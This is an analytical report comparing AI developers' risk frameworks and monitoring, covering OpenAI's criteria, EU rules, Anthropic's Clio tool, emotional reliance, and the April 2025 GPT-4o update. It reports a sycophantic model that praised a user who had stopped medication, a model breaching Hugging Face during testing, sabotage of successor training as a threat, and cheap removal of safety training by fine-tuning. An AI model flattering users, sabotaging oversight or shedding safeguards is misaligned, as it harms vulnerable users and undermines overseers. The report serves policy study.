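OpenAI ranks nuclear weapons below cyberattacks, though few harms are more severe, which is the clearest evidence that its list isn't ordered by danger alone. It explains that the basics of weapon design are public, but building a working weapon takes extensive classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. Nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons, tests whether its models refuse those requests, and plans to consult US security officials.

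Whether emotional reliance meets OpenAI's threshold depends largely on what counts as one harm. A single user's decline is serious but falls far below the threshold. Thousands of such cases together could reach it, but they would build up over months or years in separate homes, and the company could change the model in the meantime.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of the framework included persuasion as a risk category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its Critical threshold, which a model would reach if it could create content that convinces almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and didn't make it a Research Category either. Five years earlier, when the company opened GPT-3 to customers, influence operations were the misuse it worried about most.

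OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists how the company addresses persuasion risks outside the framework. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, which require a specific level of severe harm, and because many of them need solutions from society as a whole. As an example of such a solution, it mentions its support for state laws on content provenance (information about where a piece of media came from).

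The second reason is weak. A need for action by society isn't one of the five criteria, and it applies to biological weapons as well. OpenAI lists contributing to pandemic preparedness among its responses to a model that reaches the Critical biological threshold, but doesn't conclude that it can stop testing models for biological knowledge. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to persuasion but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, whose output described it as coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended at least a Research Category. A model's output is poor evidence about its developer's policy, but the recommendation is reasonable, and OpenAI's published reasons don't explain why it chose otherwise.

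OpenAI's first reason can be illustrated with a model that makes campaign messages more effective. The messages would cause thousands of deaths only if they changed enough votes to decide an election, the winner did something disastrous that the loser wouldn't have done, and nobody stopped it along the way. Journalists and opponents can respond at several points, whereas people have much less time to respond once a pathogen has begun to spread.

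However, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though its path to harm is also indirect. Its reason is that a rapid acceleration in AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, including a loss of human control over the AI. No one can list the steps leading to those consequences with much confidence either. The best argument for treating self-improvement differently from persuasion is that it could happen too fast for people to supervise, whereas public opinion usually changes slowly. But OpenAI could have judged that persuasion leaves more time to react and still kept it as a subject of research.

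### How European law orders the risks

Companies' own criteria alone no longer determine which risks come first. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

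In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the Act's threshold for training compute could soon cover hundreds of models, and they want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks at the frontier of capability.

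Signatories identify risks by two routes, the first of which is open-ended. The developer lists possible risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, using past incidents, research, and what it has learned from watching its own and similar models in use. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The developer then examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must have the three features in the legal definition. Other features strengthen the case, such as how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether it grows with the number of users.

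On the second route the developer has no such choice. Every signatory must include four risks that the drafters named:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

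The developer then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also state how much risk it will accept. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk it identifies, it may use a different criterion if capability tiers aren't suitable.

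OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can already measure it or build a way to do so, whereas under the Code a developer starts with the risk on its list and then has to find something to measure. Speed and irreversibility also count for less under the Code than they do for OpenAI, because they add weight to a risk but aren't conditions for including it.

Both persuasion and nuclear weapons therefore move up in priority. Emotional reliance might too, since mental health is among the examples and the number of users counts as a source of risk. But a developer could argue that this risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, because people also become attached to simple chatbots. The developer makes the first decision itself, but it would have to describe how it identified its risks in a report to the EU's AI Office.

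### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI responded to the new laws by writing another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, without changing its criteria. The document covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and serves as a public summary of the framework required by the European Code. OpenAI announced it on May 28, 2026, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

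It covers the same four risks as the Code, so it again includes manipulation. Its definition of severe harm is also much broader, and includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the new thresholds are at least 40 times lower for deaths and at least 200 times lower for money.

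The lower bar has not brought stricter tests in biology. The second of the three tiers for weapons, a model that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, is worded almost identically to the High threshold of 2025, and the third tier matches the old Critical threshold just as closely. The test depends on how much help the model gives, so it applies in the same way whether a novice's weapon could kill 60 people or 6,000. The lower bar mainly brings in smaller disasters, which affects what the document covers more than when a biological safeguard applies.

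A risk's place on the list can mean little at first, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. OpenAI gives three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory", though it also calls most of its work on loss of control exploratory. It adds that it doesn't yet estimate the probability and severity of manipulation as it does for the other three harms, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

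This fits poorly with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. OpenAI may still be meeting its commitments, because the public document is a summary and signatories must give the AI Office their full framework. But if the company has developed tiers for manipulation, it hasn't published them.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring also depends on how it defines the harm. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A campaign may need many accounts working together, which no laboratory test of a single model will reveal. The Code's definition places more emphasis on long conversations and personalised persuasion, including when people don't realise they are being influenced. A developer can test for that before release by having volunteers talk to the model and measuring whether they change their minds. Like the biological tests, this wouldn't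 predict large-scale outcomes such as an election result or an epidemic.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has no checklist like OpenAI's, and Anthropic deliberately doesn't define catastrophic risk by a number of deaths. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. For other harms, it points to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

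Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold is similar. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists.

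Another threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems and gives them wide access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply to major AI companies first, because a model working there could interfere with the training of its successors. The same model could fall below the threshold in a small office. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe capabilities, so they would reflect a change in the model but might not reflect a change in how much people depend on it.

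Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it tests only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. Measurability therefore affects Anthropic's priorities too, even though it isn't a formal criterion. However, Anthropic keeps the other fields within the threshold while it waits for better tests.

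Anthropic may not do everything it thinks a risk calls for, even when that risk ranks high on its list. Since the third version of the policy, in February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company stopped on its own, the companies that continued might be careless ones. OpenAI keeps the option to relax safeguards after a rival's release because of the same worry.

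In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. DeepMind considered the risk definite enough to set a threshold, which makes it harder to argue that persuasion doesn't suit this kind of framework.

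### The revision that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's criteria may change. On August 18, 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI announced that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and take better account of what future models can do and where they operate. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described the planned change more strongly, as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

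OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it named Astra the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse after release.

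The August post was about what OpenAI does once it considers a model dangerous. It didn't mention the five criteria or persuasion. A new version could therefore be much stricter about training and still put the same risks first.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

A drawback of the "measurable" criterion is that a company that tracks only the risks it can measure has less reason to develop tests for others, and without tests those risks stay off the list. Whether a risk is measurable depends partly on how much money and effort people have already put into measuring it. Biological tests exist because experts spent time writing them, and even those are approximations.

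The criterion still has a practical justification, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. A company could add twenty important risks to its framework, report no warning signs for any of them, and give the public a false sense of safety. It could also hold back a useful model because of a test that measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI can defer a risk by placing it in the Research Categories while staff work on a test for it. This is a good approach for nuclear weapons because OpenAI has said what prevents measurement, whom it will consult, and that it will study nuclear risks before radiological ones, which are probably much less severe. It has also promised periodic reviews, after which the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the framework.

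The answer doesn't work for persuasion, which OpenAI also left out of the Research Categories. OpenAI also sets no deadline for developing a test for a Research Category and doesn't say how much it will spend on one, so a risk could stay in the Research Categories for years without OpenAI breaking a commitment. The European approach puts more pressure on developers, but OpenAI still has no tiers for manipulation, which suggests that a legal duty to measure a risk doesn't immediately produce a good measurement.

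A developer could reduce the side effects of requiring a good test by using that criterion to choose what kind of work a severe risk gets. If the risk has a good test, the developer would set a threshold; otherwise, it would assign a budget, someone in charge, and a date for the next decision. OpenAI already does part of this for nuclear risks.

### Harm spread over many people

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to a serious injury for one in 100,000 of them in one year. That would be 5,000 injured people, enough to count as "thousands", but no single incident would injure more than one person. A rule that covers only incidents with over 50 deaths would not apply to any of these injuries.

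The single-incident wording appears only in the Frontier Governance Framework, as an example of what the definition includes, so OpenAI could still count other kinds of harm. The Preparedness Framework has no such wording, but its fifth criterion could exclude this harm, depending on how one reads it. Each injury may be permanent, which suggests that the harm is irremediable. But the 5,000 injuries taken together may not be, because OpenAI could notice the problem after the first few hundred and change the model to prevent the rest.

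The second reading gives the best defence of OpenAI's order. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the criteria as a way to pick the risks it must prepare for in advance. A company that waits for evidence of an engineered epidemic will act too late, but it can learn from early cases of emotional reliance and correct the product. It therefore makes sense to focus the limited effort available before release on harms that can't be corrected afterwards.

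OpenAI also replies that other policies cover the harms below its threshold. This is true, but only a partial answer. Its framework mentions research on emotional well-being and bias, and OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Anthropic likewise leaves such harms to its Usage Policy and its research on society. The absence of emotional reliance from the catastrophic risks therefore doesn't mean that either company neglects it.

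The Preparedness Framework doesn't set a level at which OpenAI must act on these harms. OpenAI has said in advance what biology result would hold back a release, but in the framework it gives no comparable figure for how many users would have to become dependent on a chatbot, or how much worse their lives would have to get. Without one, people at the company will have to decide whether a slow harm is serious enough to act on when the product is already popular and earning money.

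The defence also depends on someone noticing the first few hundred cases. In the invented example, a clinic that treats 1,000 of the chatbot's users would expect to see one injury in a hundred years. Only the developer, or someone with access to records from very many users, could recognise the pattern early enough to do much about it.

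## Watching how people use the model and revising the list

A developer can catch a harm that develops slowly in its first few hundred cases only if it watches how people use the model after release. Its staff can't just read the conversations, because people send chatbots millions of messages a day and many are private. Developers therefore rely on user reports, statistical studies of use, investigations of abusive accounts, and software that sorts conversations by topic. Even a developer with good information can be slow to act on it, as OpenAI was when some people became emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

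### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find uses that nobody at the company had thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into clusters, often thousands of them.
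3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them on a map that they can colour by language, growth or the share of requests the model refused.

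If someone asks how to put a father into a Minecraft game, the analyst sees only a cluster about video game development. Sorting 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though invented conversations may be tidier than real ones. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

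The first published results came from a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them, and writing, research and education accounted for 6 to 10% each. These results exclude business customers and anyone using Claude through an API. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it would probably miss one person's serious attempt to make a weapon. It doesn't capture what people do after the conversation and can't reliably identify their intentions. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a pattern may exist even if Clio doesn't find it.

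Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it on about 250,000 conversations each. In its account of that trial, Anthropic (2026) admits that a badly worded question can cause the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's staff rewrite their questions over several weeks. A question about whether a user seems too attached to Claude would presumably need even more care than one about programming languages.

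### Studies of what people use chatbots for

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans in 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. By purpose, 49% of use was asking, 40% was getting the model to do a task, and 11% was expression, which includes personal reflection and play. About 70% of use was unrelated to work.

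Anthropic publishes a similar study, the Economic Index, several times a year. The January 2026 edition identified over 3,000 work tasks on Claude's consumer site, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. That share had fallen to 19% in the March 2026 edition, so use had become less concentrated. The March sample was a million conversations from one week in February, according to PPC Land.

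Anthropic's June 2026 edition was the first to sample conversations continuously. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends, when people more often sought emotional support or investment advice or asked medical questions. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. A safety team that sampled conversations only during office hours would underestimate how many people go to Claude with personal problems.

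Logs don't record what people think of AI or how it affects their jobs, so Anthropic also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage data. The sample is far from representative because only 12% of respondents were women and Anthropic left out infrequent users.

The index's API data covers only traffic sent directly through Anthropic, so it leaves out requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud. Economists also choose categories to study work rather than harm. A category as broad as practical guidance can contain both a workout plan and a question about a child's fever. These studies are useful for checking a forecast of uses, but a safety team needs to ask narrower questions to find out what goes wrong.

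### Abuse investigations and user reports

Abuse investigators need to know which account did what, so Anthropic runs Clio for them without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check. It also links the results to accounts and limits access to a small number of authorised staff. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them.

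Investigators can also use Clio to find weaknesses in safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two agreed fairly well across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Developers can use these mismatches as cases in the next round of tests.

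These investigations cover part of Anthropic's direct API traffic but exclude some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. Someone who spreads a harmful project across several companies' models may also look harmless to each company.

User reports include complaints, emails and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on answers. Users can report what happened after the conversation ended, which the logs don't show. But only some users report anything, and reports are bad at catching harms that feel pleasant at the time. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot understands them better than any person does will probably press thumbs-up.

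The developer has no usage logs for a downloaded model, so it depends on what users choose to tell it and what journalists and outside researchers discover.

### Early signs of emotional reliance

OpenAI had a hint of the problem in 2024, when outside testers tried a new, more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that these testers said "thank you" to the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

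The voice feature led OpenAI to begin its first research on users' emotional well-being, with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions. MIT ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for about a month. The researchers published their findings in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* on March 21, 2025.

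Emotional conversations were rare overall. Even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, only a small group had them often, and its members were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The researchers noted that averages across all users could hide such a group.

In the trial, MIT compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice, as well as personal and non-personal conversations. The engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes.

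The result about heavy users was a warning, but the trial couldn't show whether long hours with a chatbot make people lonelier or lonely people spend more hours with one. The trial was also too small to reveal much about severe cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, and a random sample of 981 users would contain only one or two of them. Both studies excluded people under 18.

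The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders got a different kind of warning from a wave of emails whose senders said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

The study gave the safety researchers one practical idea, to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees told the Times that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try a break reminder, which takes little work to add and is easy to remove.

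### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was much more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

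By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

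An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI's review before release didn't stop the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included neither a specific test for sycophancy nor the company's research on emotional reliance, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns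 and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI attributes this partly to people starting to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it says it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, also said that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

Georgetown Law focuses more on the company's priorities. It notes that many safety researchers left in 2024 and that, two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. It also argues that OpenAI gave too much weight to whether an answer pleased the user at that moment, and objects that nobody outside the company could verify the fixes OpenAI announced.

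OpenAI might have missed the problem even without the staff cuts. Longer testing wouldn't have helped much if nobody was testing for flattery, although a larger team might have written such a test. But OpenAI can't blame much of the failure on surprise, because its Model Spec already told its models not to be sycophantic and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions about sycophancy that OpenAI could have started with, though they might not have included a user who reports hearing radio signals.

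After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems even if the evidence was approximate or came from testers' impressions.

### The October 2025 estimates and tests

OpenAI took longer to add a test for emotional reliance. After GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI said the new model had improved in this area and that the company was working on further changes. On October 27, just over seven months after the study with MIT, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the baseline safety tests it runs on new models. These tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

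The announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. The test scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where a score of 1 means every answer was acceptable.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
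| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 0.03% |
| Baseline test, August model | 0.273 | 0.874 (intent), 0.805 (instructions) | 0.507 |
| Baseline test, October model | 0.926 | 0.933 (intent), 0.890 (instructions) | 0.976 |
| Estimated drop in bad answers in real use since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
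| Drop in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The numbers of people come from multiplying each share by 800 million, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* did. They can't be added together because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported over 900 million weekly users. If the shares hadn't changed, that would mean at least 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and at least 1.35 million in each of the other two groups.

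All these estimates are rough, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 560,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 799,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

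The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been ill or suicidal anyway. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. To find out whether ChatGPT worsens users' mental health, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all.

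The October model was better by every measure in the table, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On emotional reliance, the failure rate in the baseline test fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. OpenAI estimated a drop of about 80% in real use, while clinicians found only 42% fewer bad answers. The gap is more puzzling because the clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, not with the August model, which OpenAI had said was already better than GPT-4o.

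The design of the baseline test probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was likely to score low, and its failure rate on the test is a poor guide to how often it failed in ordinary use. OpenAI also trained the new model with the same detailed guides to good and bad answers that it uses to track performance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so their judgement wasn't a perfect standard either.

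### Later results and lawsuits

The MIT lab also tested the improved model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, a problem close to the original concern about heavy use.

OpenAI has continued to test later models on difficult conversations. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model responded more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests drawn from real use. In 2025, Platformer had asked for new data on whether fewer users were showing the signs of harm that OpenAI tracks. Safer responses alone wouldn't show that the number had fallen, because use can grow at the same time.

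Platformer also doubts that OpenAI's incentives favour reducing dependence. The company wants people to rely on ChatGPT for work, entertainment and browsing, while trying to make some distressed users less attached to it. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers AI to people, the chatbot recommends human company and then asks what makes talking to it feel better.

Families and state governments have taken similar complaints to court. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm to keep users engaged. In another suit, a mother claims that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

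Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Also on October 14, four people filed private suits in San Francisco through a legal group that had already filed about a dozen.

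These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits can't show how common the harm is. But the courts could make OpenAI hand over internal documents, which might answer Georgetown Law's questions about who knew of the risk before April 2025 and who approved the release.

### Setting a trigger for a new test

By the end of March 2025, OpenAI had warnings from its voice testers, its own safety researchers and the users who had emailed its executives. Different people held each warning, and nobody seems to have been responsible for combining them. Each was also easy to dismiss on its own, because the testers had only an impression, the researchers' study was small and the emails were anecdotes. The people deciding on the April update also had favourable numbers to weigh against the warnings.

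A developer could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what evidence will require a new test. For example, it could promise to write a rough test within 30 days if any two of the following happen:

- testers record the same concern about two different releases;
- a study links a pattern of use to harm, even without proving the cause;
- at least 50 users describe the same troubling experience in one month;
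- a classifier finds a potentially harmful pattern in more than 100,000 people a week.

Agreeing on the numbers before a release is at stake matters more than their exact values. Counting people helps, because 0.15% sounds negligible even when it means 1.2 million people. Requiring two kinds of evidence also prevents a single alarming email or badly worded classifier from creating work for everyone.

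Under this rule, the MIT study would have met one condition in March 2025, and the emails might have met another. Thirty days after the study's publication was April 20, four days before OpenAI began rolling out the update. A test for emotional reliance might not have caught flattery, and it's easy to design a rule that fits a past case. But even 200 conversations with lonely, angry or deluded users would have given the uneasy testers something to show their colleagues.

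In the first version of such a test, the developer can run the old and new models on the same conversations and require a named person to explain in writing if the new one does worse. This version doesn't need a pass mark, which would be difficult to set when clinicians disagree on about a quarter of answers. Once the developer has results from several releases, it can decide what score should block a release.

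Measuring how common a problem is needn't cost much either. If 0.15% of users show a sign of it, a random sample of 100,000 users should include about 150 of them, give or take about 24 by chance. Getting clinicians to check whether the classifier is right is harder and more expensive. A developer would also have to retire tests that no longer find anything, or its staff would spend more and more time on old problems.

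Small companies see too few cases to rely on the same kind of statistics. If the homework helper had 2,000 students and the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning applied to them, about three students a week would show signs of it. The start-up would have to respond to the first of them, and it couldn't tell from so few whether a model update had made things worse. The model's developer could compare cases across many such products, but only if its contracts let it see them or its customers report them.

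## Dividing the work with companies that build on the model

A developer's contracts determine who may read the logs, what a customer may build, which safety duties the customer takes on, and when the developer may end the arrangement.

### What the developer hands over

A usage policy lists what customers must and must not do with a model. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's policy requires companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to graphic sexual or violent content. A rule like this covers thousands of products, but it doesn't give a toy maker a test to run or a score to reach.

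Developers also publish documentation, usually including a system card that describes what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company that sells an AI companion needs to know this, but the warning only helps if the company reads it and tests for the problem.

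Some developers also supply safety tools. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text for sexual, violent and other harmful content, and Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that anyone can download. The customer still has to connect the tool, choose the score at which it blocks a reply, and write the message that users will see instead.

Customers accept the usage policy as part of a contract that usually makes them responsible for their own products and users. The developer of a hosted model can suspend the account of a customer that breaks the rules. Suspension takes effect quickly, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the customer may be able to return under another name.

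### Who can run which tests

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing safety testing into three levels. Capability tests examine what a model produces, regardless of who is using it. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact tests look for wider effects on society, the economy and the environment.

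Each level roughly suits a different party. The model's developer is best placed to test capability because it has the model before anyone else. The company that builds the product knows its users and can watch them try the product. Governments and independent researchers are better placed to study wider effects, which may appear only when many products are in use.

For the homework helper, the model's developer would measure how often the model explains algebra incorrectly. The start-up would test whether some 14-year-olds using the finished tool notice the mistakes. An education ministry could later compare exam results in schools that use such tools and schools that don't.

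Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing tests were at the first level. The division has blurred since 2023, partly because developers now run popular products themselves. OpenAI's trial with MIT, for example, tested human interaction. AI agents that work unsupervised for hours are also harder to place on the scale, because its middle level covers a person using a system.

The second level is the hardest to assign when two companies are involved. The start-up has access to the students, but only the developer can inspect the model's training. Each needs the other's help to test properly, so they need to agree on who will run each test and who will see the results.

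### How customers change a model's risks

Even good test results from the developer can stop being valid once a customer changes the model. Williams and colleagues describe how such changes can raise risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards.

A customer can make a model more capable without changing it. They can connect it to a web browser, write software that splits a long job among several copies of it, or have it produce many answers and use a second model to pick the best. The customer can also fine-tune the model on better examples, including examples the model wrote.

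In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues measured such gains by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied matched more than a fivefold increase, and many matched more than a twentyfold one. If a model cost $100 million to train, a customer might spend less than $1 million on fine-tuning and get a result on one benchmark that would otherwise have required five times the training compute. The gains depend heavily on the benchmark, so the fine-tuned model wouldn't necessarily be better at everything.

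Safeguards can weaken because a model's refusals also come from training, usually a fairly small amount near the end. Further training adjusts the same weights and can undo some of that earlier training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. The experiments with harmless datasets showed that a customer can weaken safeguards by accident.

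A customer that fine-tunes a model should repeat the developer's safety tests on the new version, but often can't because it may not have the test questions. A customer that has access to the model only through an API also can't inspect its internals to find out what changed.

### Whether to regulate downstream developers

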